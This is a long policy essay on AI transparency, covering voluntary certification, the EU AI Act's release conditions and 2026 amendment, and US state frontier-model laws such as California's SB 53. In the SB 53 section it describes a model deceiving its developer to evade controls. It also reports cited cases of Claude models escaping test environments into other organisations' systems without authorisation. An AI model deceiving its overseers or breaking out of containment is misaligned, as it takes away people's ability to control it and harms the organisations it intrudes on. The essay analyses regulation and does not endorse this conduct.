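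A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 avoids this problem because it covers the organisation's procedures, such as those for monitoring the conditions in which a model operates and controlling its inputs and outputs. It makes no claim about how well anyone can understand a particular model. Kuch and Kirmes argue that for black-box systems, whose behaviour is hard to predict, these certificates are currently "the only trust anchor available". They expect the certificates to be useful in tenders and in dealings between businesses. A bank might reasonably prefer a certified vendor, but it would still have to ask for the model's error rates.

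An evaluator can also certify how a black box behaves without explaining how it works. Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Certification of Machine Learning-Based Distributed Systems*, propose separate certificates for the training data, the training process and the finished model, each with a measure and a threshold. In one trial, they trained a bail-setting model on Connecticut records, then varied each defendant's race and gender and nothing else. They refused the certificate because the variance in the predicted amounts was about 220 million, equivalent to a standard deviation of nearly $15,000, and the permitted variance was 200. The test gives a clear answer that courts could use, but Anisetti and colleagues chose the threshold themselves, and they note that researchers have proposed more than 20 definitions of fairness, some of which conflict.

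Evidence that developers want these certificates is limited. IEEE names the City of Vienna as a user of CertifAIEd, while TÜV AUSTRIA describes its scheme without saying how many certificates it has issued. The Swiss use cases, on skin lesions and the detection of vehicles on construction sites, were trials of the method. Malta's government opened an earlier voluntary scheme in summer 2020, with a dedicated regulator and accredited auditors, but nobody had applied when Cihon and colleagues reviewed it in May 2021. In Australia, a "Turing Certificate" modelled partly on the Fairtrade label was still only a proposal three years after the country's chief scientist suggested it.

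Certificates may still work once buyers want them, even if uptake is low now. In the lemons example, banks pay 100 for a certified model because they know what the certificate means. If they have never heard of it, they will keep offering 70 or less, and a good vendor will not spend 5 on it. IEEE's scheme may be harder for buyers to understand because they have to learn the difference between the "Assessed with CertifAIEd AI Ethics" logo, which IEEE-licensed assessors can give a product, and full certification, which is a further step with its own fee.

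### Flexibility, speed and reach

Advocates of voluntary schemes mainly argue that certifiers can adapt their requirements to the product. Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German expert network on AI, developed this argument in a white paper, which Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel summarise in *Certification of AI systems* (2020). They propose basing the need for a certificate on a system's "criticality", which depends on the danger it poses to people and other legally protected interests, and on how much room people have to intervene. The same product can be harmless in one setting and critical in another. In its account of the white paper, *Certification of AI* (2020), Germany's national academy of engineering, acatech, gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, which is fairly unproblematic until it starts sending data to its manufacturer.

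Under the German proposal, companies that seek a certificate voluntarily can assess criticality themselves. Every certificate would cover six minimum criteria, including transparency, safety and non-discrimination. Developers could also earn a "certification plus" for qualities such as user-friendliness and sustainability. A single legal minimum gives developers no way to show that they have exceeded it. Heesen and colleagues hope that this approach will avoid overregulation, but they recommend that the state regulate more critical uses, such as software that allocates university places, and consider bans or restrictions for the most critical ones.

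Certification criteria can also differ by industry. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) notes that sector-by-sector standards are already common in environmental certification, and that the European Union's data protection regulation encourages voluntary seals and marks. Criteria for lenders could cover error rates by group, for example, and criteria for hospitals could cover explanations that physicians can use. The paper also warns that such schemes amount to privatising regulation, since certifiers depend on fees from the firms they certify.

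Certifiers can start before legislators agree on a law. Malta's scheme opened four years before the EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and TÜV AUSTRIA published its white paper in 2021. Certifiers can also revise their criteria without a parliament's approval. For *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit spoke to experts in fields such as cybersecurity, aerospace and medical devices. It found that effective schemes were transparent, adaptable and interoperable, and that useful flexibility included being able to remove a poorly performing certifier. But it recognised that a scheme must decide how strict to make its entry requirements for certifiers, because competition between them could lower standards.

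Voluntary certificates can also cover products and organisations that rules for high-risk AI leave out. Certifiers can assess people and organisations as well as products. Cihon and colleagues suggest that non-profit and open-source developers could use certificates to gain users' confidence, and that governments could seek international certification to show that their military AI complies with humanitarian law. In 2024 a working group at the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute described certification as one cornerstone of AI governance, which leaves room for other rules.

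Cihon and colleagues cite encouraging evidence from other industries. Studies of ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, found that certified companies were more likely to have the practices the certificate describes, and that these practices went with better environmental performance. This does not prove that certification improved the companies, because greener ones may have been more likely to apply. That uncertainty matters less in the lemons example, where buyers only use the certificate to identify products that are already good, than it does if the aim is to make careless developers change.

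Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that compulsory programmes achieve higher compliance, though voluntary ones are sometimes more cost-effective. Voluntary certificates only work if customers value them and can tell good ones from bad ones. Loan applicants have little influence here, because they don't choose the bank's credit model. A consumer group could help by creating a seal that applicants recognise, and Heesen and colleagues suggest that civil society organisations could run conformity checks.

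### When the certified system changes

A certificate describes the system the assessor examined, but developers often retrain their models, and some systems continue to learn during use. TÜV AUSTRIA audits certified applications every year and requires recertification after three years. A vendor that retrained its credit model monthly would produce 36 versions before recertification. Many of the changes might be trivial, but a new batch of loan records could unintentionally change the error rate for a small group.

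Reassessing every version would be expensive. Müller-Quade, who co-led the German white paper, told acatech that existing certification is often too slow, and that developers sometimes leave IT systems unimproved because recertification costs too much. In the lemons example, a good vendor has a margin of 20 before certification. If each assessment costs 5 per model sold, the first certificate and three renewals use up the whole margin, and good models leave the market again.

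Heesen and colleagues recommend repeating certification regularly for systems that continue to learn, with more thorough tests where more is at stake. Lighter tests would reduce the cost of certifying low-risk products, but a system could still change between assessments without being checked.

Automation could narrow the gap. Forster and colleagues built software that records every version of a model's code, settings and data. When the code or data changes, the software automatically retrains and retests the model and stores the results. A developer can use it to track compliance continuously, or a certifier can use it to test a client's model. This works well for properties a computer can measure, such as accuracy under camera noise, but less well for human oversight or for whether a physician understands an explanation, because someone still has to judge the result. If the developer runs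 the tests, the assessor also has to check that the records are complete.

Another approach is to certify things that change more slowly than the model. A management system under ISO/IEC 42001 can stay in place through many retrainings, and Cihon and colleagues recommend emphasising durable governance criteria, such as ethics training for developers. Under the proposal by Anisetti and colleagues, a vendor could in principle keep its certificate for the training process while an assessor rechecked the new data and the new model. But the most durable certificates reveal least about the version a bank is using, because a vendor can follow an excellent retraining procedure and still produce a worse model.

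The criteria also need updating. IEEE concedes that without revision its certification may diverge from current practice. Cihon and colleagues suggest that an expert body review the criteria periodically, with a budget for research and a clause that ends the programme if nobody updates them.

Large language models are still the hardest systems to certify. Forster and colleagues say their scheme will need new objectives and methods for these models, because the models' outputs depend heavily on context and are sometimes unpredictable. A lender may also build its customer chatbot on another company's model, which that company can update at any time. A certificate for the chatbot would then have to cover changes that the lender does not control and the assessor may not be able to inspect.

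## The case for making transparency a condition of release, and the European Union's rules

Under voluntary approaches, a vendor can publish nothing, ignore every certificate and still sell its credit model. A release condition requires the vendor to document, explain or register the model before selling it. Supporters of such conditions think the voluntary approaches have weaknesses that better-informed buyers would not fix.

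One weakness of relying on competition for buyers is that it does little for rejected applicants, who did not choose the model and cannot refuse to buy it. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public guide to the EU law of that name, gives a similar reason for regulating. People often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether a job candidate or benefits claimant has been unfairly disadvantaged. The employer may still be satisfied with the system, since it never learns how the rejected candidates would have done.

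Some vendors also tend to remain silent where disclosure is optional. When disclosure has a cost, those with the worst models stay silent, and these are the models applicants have most reason to worry about. Other vendors may never have measured their error rates by group, and banks may not know to ask, but a legislator can require them to do the measurement.

The test alone would not protect applicants. Once banks know what each model is worth, the models' prices adjust to match, so a bank has no reason to prefer the better one. Applicants gain only if vendors build better models or someone else acts on the results, such as a regulator that enforces discrimination law. The case for a release condition is therefore stronger where people already have legal rights they cannot use without information.

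Regulators also have the most leverage over a developer before the first sale. Suppose that documenting a model costs 15 and the vendor expects to earn 100 from it. If a regulator looks for undocumented models after release and finds one in ten, documentation is cheaper only if the fine is above 150. If the regulator has to see the documents before the vendor can sell, a vendor that doesn't write them loses the 100, so the regulator needs no fine. Once banks have built the model into their own systems after release, an order to withdraw it hurts them as well as the vendor. Documents are also easier to write while the developers still remember what they tried and rejected.

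This calculation holds only if someone looks at the documents before the sale. If the law merely requires them to exist, a vendor can start selling without them and risk action by the regulator.

### Publishing, keeping records and obtaining approval

Release conditions vary in who sees the information and when. Under a duty to publish, the developer must make certain facts public when the product goes on sale. Outsiders can see when something is missing, so competitors and journalists can help enforce the duty. However, legislators will hesitate to require developers to publish anything that applicants could game or rivals could copy.

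A record-keeping duty requires the developer to write detailed documents and show them to a regulator on request. The documents can include trade secrets because the regulator keeps them confidential. However, the public cannot tell whether the documents exist, and a regulator with a small staff will read few of them.

If approval is required, the developer must wait to release the product until an authority or independent assessor has examined it. This gives the regulator the full leverage of the example above, but it delays release and makes the result depend on the assessor's competence.

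| Duty | What happens if the developer ignores it | Example in EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | Anyone can notice the gap | Public register entry for a credit model |
| Keep records | The regulator may find out later and impose a fine | Technical documentation for the same model |
| Obtain approval | The developer cannot lawfully start selling | Outside assessment of some biometric systems |

The EU's AI Act contains all of these duties. It imposes few or no obligations for most AI systems. The strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two main groups. The first is AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as lending and hiring. The second is AI that serves as a safety component of products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts.

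### A credit model's route to market

The EU adopted the Act in 2024, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended it. Under the amended Act, the high-risk rules will apply to new credit models from 2 December 2027.

A vendor first has to decide whether its model is high-risk. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains that a model that scores individuals for credit is high-risk unless its purpose is to detect fraud. A model that scores only companies is outside this category. Recruitment software is also listed as high-risk because, according to the European Commission's *Employment*, it may perpetuate past discrimination. The Commission treats a candidate-ranking tool as high-risk where its scores are a primary input to the decision, even if a recruiter makes the final choice.

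The vendor must then complete technical documentation before it sells the model. Annex IV of the Act sets out the contents, which include the model's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the developers set the model to optimise, where the training data came from, and the results of tests for accuracy and discriminatory effects. Selbst and Barocas wanted documents of this kind so that outsiders could judge a rule that makes no intuitive sense, but under the Act the readers are regulators. The vendor keeps the file for ten years and shows it on request to the national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale. A body that enforces equality law can obtain the file through that authority. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

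A vendor needs data that European privacy law tightly restricts to test for discrimination by ethnic origin or health. The Act allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias if no other data, including synthetic data, would work. In 2026 legislators extended this permission to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. A bank can therefore use such data about its own applicants to test a purchased model for bias, but the new article does not require it to.

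Along with the documentation, the vendor gives every bank that buys the model instructions for use. The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires these instructions to cover the model's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, and the measures that let bank staff oversee the model. They must also describe any changes to the model that the vendor has already planned.

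The vendor of a credit model then carries out the conformity assessment itself. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, that the documentation demonstrates compliance, and that it developed the model as the documentation describes. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking legal responsibility for compliance, and adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. Software can carry the mark in digital form.

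Before the first sale, the vendor must also register the model in an EU database. *Annex VIII* requires the entry to include a "basic and concise description" of the model's inputs and operating logic, a copy of the declaration, and the instructions for use. Article 13 addresses the instructions only to deployers, but under *Article 71* the public can read the database entries. A consumer group could therefore look up a credit model's stated accuracy if it knew which model the bank used. The Commission's site for the *High-Risk AI Systems Database* is still headed "POC", a common abbreviation for "proof of concept".

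The database is least informative about AI systems for policing and border control. The European Commission's text of *Article 49* puts these systems in a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see, and their providers do not submit instructions for use. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead.

Under Article 86, a rejected applicant who is significantly affected by the decision can also ask the bank to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The bank's duty to explain arises after the decision, so it is not a condition of release. Disclosure at release still matters, because a bank that bought a black box can explain little beyond what the vendor has told it.

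The vendor must repeat the conformity assessment if it substantially modifies the model. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the vendor planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. The vendor in the last section that retrained its model every month might therefore need only one assessment if it had described the retraining in advance. This solves the problem of cost, but if the error rate for a small group rises unexpectedly in version 20, the only safeguard is the vendor's own monitoring.

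### What Article 13 leaves undefined

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The Act does not define "sufficiently". In the earlier loan example, a model gives an applicant with high debt and a missed payment a 0.60 risk of default. One vendor might tell banks only that about six in ten such applicants default. Another might add a Shapley attribution that assigns 0.20 of the risk to the debt and 0.30 to the missed payment. A third might provide the full four-cell table. Each would help the bank interpret the output, but only the table shows whether paying down the debt would get the applicant a loan.

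The article's one test is that the type and degree of transparency must be appropriate for the provider and the deployer to meet their other duties. A bank's duties include assigning competent people to oversee the model. If those people cannot spot a mistake from the scores, a regulator could argue that the model is not transparent enough. That argument might work against a very opaque model, but a vendor would learn little from it about what to build.

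The list of what the instructions must contain has similar gaps. Four of the seven items on a system's characteristics and performance apply only "where applicable" or "when appropriate". One is any capability the system has for explaining its output, which a vendor whose model has no explanation tool could leave blank. Another is performance for particular groups. A vendor would struggle to argue that this is irrelevant to a credit model, but it makes that judgement first and may never have to defend it, so disclosing error rates by group remains partly at its discretion even under mandatory rules.

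Supporters of the wording can reply that no single standard would suit both a credit score and a tumour scan. Requiring Shapley values in 2024 would have tied the law to a method that cannot distinguish between the two loan models above. The legislators chose a general duty and left the detail to technical standards, which are behind schedule.

### Who checks before the sale

Most providers of high-risk systems do their own assessments, as the vendor of the credit model does. The European Commission's text of *Article 43* requires only some of them to use a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU member state has designated for this work.

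| System | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Credit scoring, hiring, education, public benefits, critical infrastructure, courts, and most policing and migration uses | The provider |
| Biometric systems whose provider fully applies harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric systems where standards are missing or the provider applies only part of them | A notified body |
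| Products under other EU safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires |

Harmonised standards are European technical standards, and authorities presume that a provider that follows one meets the requirements it covers. Until these standards exist, a company that sells remote facial recognition needs a notified body to examine its quality management system and technical documentation. If the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, the market surveillance authority examines them instead. Once the standards exist, a company that applies them in full can assess itself, so the duty to obtain approval may shrink as more standards appear.

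Medical-device law would normally require a notified body for an image classifier for diagnosing skin cancer, like the one in the Swiss certification trial. The European Parliament and Council clarified in 2026 that adding high-risk AI to a product does not in itself oblige the manufacturer to use one.

Nobody outside the company has to examine a credit or hiring tool before it goes on sale, so the argument from leverage applies only weakly to the Act's best-known examples. The pressure to comply comes mostly from the threat of a fine, which can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. For a vendor with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum is €30 million. If the regulator caught one offender in ten and always imposed the maximum, the vendor would still save money on average by skipping any documentation that cost more than €3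 million.

Self-assessment still binds a vendor more than a promise to behave well would. The vendor must sign a declaration that could later be shown to be false, and a competitor can check whether the model is in the database. Public authorities may not use a high-risk system that its provider failed to register as required. The Commission can extend notified-body assessment to credit, hiring and the other self-assessed uses without a new law, but it must first consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

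### General-purpose models and chatbots

A large language model has no single use that would place it on the high-risk list, so legislators wrote separate duties for its developer. These have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The European Commission's text of *Article 53* sets them out:

- The developer keeps technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, and gives it to regulators on request.
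- It gives companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits.
- It adopts a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- It publishes a summary of the content it used for training, following an official template.

Only the training-data summary has to be public. A developer that releases a model and its parameters under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare the documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. This exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". Under the Act, a model is presumed to be in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

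The information for other companies would help the lender in the last section, which built its chatbot on someone else's model. If that lender adapts a general chatbot product to score loan applicants, it takes on heavier duties because it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. In 2026 legislators specified that the original provider must then give it documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, and they made a breach of this duty punishable by a fine. However, the original provider has none of these duties if it has clearly barred customers from turning its product into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of use may be enough, and a cautious developer has good reason to include one.

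Developers can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet their mandatory duties under Article 53. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers may rely on it until a harmonised standard exists. Those that follow neither the Code nor a standard must show the Commission in some other way that they comply.

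According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a research briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission presents the Code as comparable to harmonised standards, but only standards bring the presumption of compliance. As of that month, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models.

Article 50 applies to chatbots whether or not they are high-risk. Providers must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated. The European Commission says that providers must meet these duties before they put a system on the market, so the duties are also conditions of release. They took effect on 2 August 2026, although providers of systems already on sale had until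 2 December to add the marking. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the maximum fine is the same €15 million or 3% of turnover.

These notices are easy to provide and check, but they reveal very little. A customer who learns that a lender's assistant is a chatbot still doesn't know how accurate its answers are.

### The 2026 amendment

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write standards for the rules by April 2025. According to the European Parliament briefing, they missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. Several member states were also slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

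The European Parliament approved a postponement on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents national governments, followed on 29 June. The resulting law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, is dated 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and came into force three days later, less than a week before the old deadline.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as credit and hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
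| AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still preparing the others. Much like ISO/IEC 42001, the published standard covers how a vendor organises its development work and maintains its procedures. It does not specify how transparent a credit model has to be.

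Another change reduces what providers must tell the public. A provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk even though its use is on the high-risk list. It must still register the system, but legislators removed the original Act's requirement to publish a short summary of its reasons. Outsiders can now see which exemption the provider claims, but not why it thinks the exemption applies. Regulators can still ask for the full assessment.

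But legislators strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Its remit now includes most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI within very large online platforms and search engines. It can inspect a company's premises and order the company to explain a system and give access to it. A company that refuses risks a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. These powers could reveal far more about a system than a register entry, but only to the AI Office and only for systems it chooses to investigate.

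### Objections from both sides

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo sees the amendment as a missed opportunity to fix the law, because the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only gave the EU more time.

Defenders of the Act can point to real reductions. Smaller companies can write shorter documentation, and AI that only adds convenience to a product no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. Legislators also moved machinery from the Act's direct requirements to the separate machinery safety law. But Raposo's description is fair for a large vendor of credit models, because almost all the duties survive. The European Parliament and Council intended to ease compliance without lowering the level of protection. Whether the duties are excessive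 depends on what they cost and whether anyone uses the information, and the amendment is not evidence of either. The duties to document how a model works and test it for bias are easier to defend than the burden of guessing what "sufficiently transparent" means, because a competent vendor should document and test its models anyway.

The opposite objection is that the delay leaves applicants without these protections for another sixteen months and rewards standards bodies and governments for missing deadlines. The official answer, in the European Parliament's press release on the vote, *AI Act* (2026), is that postponement prevents legal uncertainty. The vote was 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions, but these totals do not show how many dissenters thought the delay too long and how many thought the changes too timid.

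The official answer is strongest for biometric systems. Without harmonised standards, their providers would have needed notified bodies while member states were still setting up the arrangements for designating them. The answer is weaker for credit and hiring systems, because their providers carry out their own assessments whether or not standards exist, and most of the documentation does not depend on how Article 13 is interpreted. For example, a vendor can record where its training data came from before CEN and CENELEC finish the standards. Legislators could have introduced the documentation and registration duties on time and postponed only the vaguer requirements. But they would then have been enforcing part of the law in countries without a working regulator, and vendors might have had to rewrite their files once the standards appeared.

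For some products the delay could be permanent. If a vendor lawfully sells even one copy of a credit model before 2 December 2027, it may keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the postponement gives vendors sixteen more months to use it, and a vendor with a poorly documented model has good reason to release it early.

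The exemption may cover fewer models over time, because lenders need models that reflect current economic conditions and vendors eventually redesign them. But if retraining an old model on new loan records doesn't count as a significant change in its design, a vendor could keep an undocumented model up to date for years.

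## Disclosure duties for the most capable models in the United States

Congress has not passed a general law on AI transparency, so the main disclosure duties for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) come from the states. California acted first with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom offered the law as a blueprint for other states "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". New York and Illinois have since passed very similar laws.

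These laws require developers to disclose how they assess and manage the risk that a model will contribute to a catastrophe. They do not address unfair credit scores or hiring decisions.

### Which developers and risks SB 53 covers

GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces the text of the law, which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ calculations. That threshold is ten times the level at which EU law presumes "systemic risk". A company that has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties.

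A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
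- evade the control of its developer or user.

A model that wrongly refused loans to a million people would not meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. A lender that builds a chatbot on a frontier model can learn from the developer's SB 53 documents the model's intended uses and how the developer tested it for catastrophic risks, but the law does not entitle the lender to error rates by group.

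### What developers have to disclose

| Disclosure | Who makes it | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Reviewed yearly, with material changes published within 30 days | The public |
| Basic facts about a new model | All frontier developers | Before or at deployment | The public |
| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments and results | Large frontier developers | Before or at deployment | The public |
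| Summary of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services |

The framework is a document in which the developer explains how it manages catastrophic risk. It must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model's abilities dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, and the security of unreleased models. The developer must also follow the framework.

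The report on a new model can be short. A smaller frontier developer lists the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use, along with a website and a way to contact the company. A large developer adds summaries of its risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. Developers can include all of this in the model cards or system cards that many already publish.

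"Deploying" a model means making it available to others for use, so a model that stays inside the company needs no public report. The Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

Incident reports are also confidential. From 2027 the office will give the legislature and governor a yearly report containing only anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

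The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow and covers four kinds of event. Unauthorised access to a model's parameters and loss of control over a model count only if they lead to death or injury. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

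*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four cases, reported by Anthropic, in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. If a break-in like that injured nobody and did limited damage, SB 53 would require a report only if the model had also deceived its developer in the way described above. Many people would still want a regulator to hear about it.

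### Redactions and penalties

SB 53 allows developers to redact published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law does not require anyone outside the company to check the redactions before publication.

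The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

Penalties go up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. The penalty clause names only large frontier developers, so it does not penalize smaller ones that breach their duties. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue, and the leading developers are much larger.

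Outsiders can notice a missing report, but it is much harder to catch a developer that skips a safety test promised in its framework. If one in ten such violations were detected, as in the EU example, the expected penalty would be at most $100,000, so the risk to the company's reputation may deter it more than the fine.

### Disclosure without approval

SB 53 makes disclosure a condition of release by requiring a developer to publish its report before or when it deploys a new model. No official has to read the report or approve the release first, and the law sets no limit on how risky a released model can be. A developer could publish an honest assessment showing a serious catastrophic risk and release the model the same day without breaching SB 53, as long as the release was consistent with its framework.

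The framework is the law's only limit on what a developer may release. If a company has promised not to deploy a model above a certain threshold, deploying one would violate the law. However, the company can change the framework, and it then has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The public might therefore not learn that the company had loosened a threshold until after the model was on sale.

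An earlier California law, AB 2013, also requires developers to post documentation about the data used to train a generative AI system before they make it publicly available to Californians. Generative systems are those that produce content such as text or images. The duty began on 1 January 2026, covers systems released since the start of 2022, and applies again after each substantial modification. It depends on what a system does rather than how much computing power was used to train it, so it reaches many more developers than SB 53. It would cover a lender's chatbot, but not a model that only produces credit scores.

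### The reasoning behind "trust but verify"

SB 53 follows the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, by an expert group that advised the governor. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning. Policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because AI changes so quickly that acting early may entrench bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Developers hold much of the relevant expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence for those practices, and gives public bodies ways to verify what they say. Legislators can later use that evidence to write better laws.

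Legislators are less sure which tests matter for frontier models than for credit models, so they ask frontier developers to explain their choices. The argument for documenting a credit model is different because legislators already know what they want to find out, such as error rates by group.

The legislature also found in SB 53 that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them were reporting consistently or sufficiently. A common list of required contents makes it easier to compare companies and notice what one has left out.

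SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier proposals would have required third-party audits and a "kill switch" for some AI. The final law requires neither. Developers must describe their approach to outside assessment, but the law sets no minimum amount of assessment.

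The state relies partly on employees to expose false claims. Developers may not retaliate against employees working on critical safety risks who report a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company and update them monthly on the investigation. SB 53 does not extend these protections to other employees who notice a problem.

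Ziosi and colleagues identify several decisions that California still has to make, including which companies the law should cover. A fixed computing threshold is simple, but it could miss a capable model that a developer trained more efficiently. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law applies to them and whether outsiders can check.

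The state also has to decide how much detail a framework needs. A company can mention all ten subjects in a few general paragraphs, and SB 53 doesn't specify how precise a threshold must be. Officials will need a way to sort incident reports by urgency. Ziosi and colleagues say that California should make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, which may be difficult under the current definition.

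Their most far-reaching concern is AI that fully automates AI research and rapidly improves itself. Much of that could happen inside a company before it deploys anything. The public would then have no deployment report to read, and the state would depend on the confidential summaries.

The report's contributors are well informed, but some are no longer outsiders. Since working on it, one writer has moved to the Office of Emergency Services and another to Anthropic, and an advisory group member has joined OpenAI. These moves don't make their analysis wrong, but a reader might give less weight to their support for the basic design than to their list of what is unfinished.

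### New York, Illinois and outside audits

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act use the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three laws.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
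| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year, for large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

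The biggest difference is that Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to assess whether it has substantially complied with the law. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with specialists in frontier-model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer's payment to the auditor may not depend on the result.

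The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. In the report, the auditor describes any material departures from the law, recommends improvements, assesses the developer's internal controls, and lists the methods used and any conflicts of interest.

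Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. The state also gets a redacted copy. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) lets officials request access to the report, but the permitted redactions still apply. The auditor may therefore be the only outsider who sees all the evidence, which makes its independence especially important.

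Other states are starting to regulate auditors. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the campaign group Transparency Coalition, describes two California bills from 2026. One would have a state agency convene working groups to write standards for auditors, and the other creates a public registry and bars unregistered firms from offering AI audits. Virginia has told a legislative commission to study licensing. Illinois is the only one of the three that requires a developer to hire an auditor.

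### When the developer writes the standard

The most serious objection to these laws is that developers choose the standard by which the state judges them. Suppose two companies have equally capable models. The first promises to withhold any model that reaches a stated score on a test of how much it can help someone make biological weapons, while the second promises only to consider suitable safeguards. If both models reach that score and both companies release them, only the first company has violated its framework. Because these laws punish broken promises, a cautious lawyer would advise a company to promise as little as possible. Frameworks could become vaguer than they were when publication was voluntary.

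Defenders can reply that the vagueness is at least public. Customers, researchers and journalists can compare the two frameworks and ask why only one company names a threshold. A company that later weakens a threshold must publish its reasons. This pressure works only if people read the documents and are suspicious of vague promises. Jin and colleagues found in the laboratory that many people are not suspicious enough of what others leave out.

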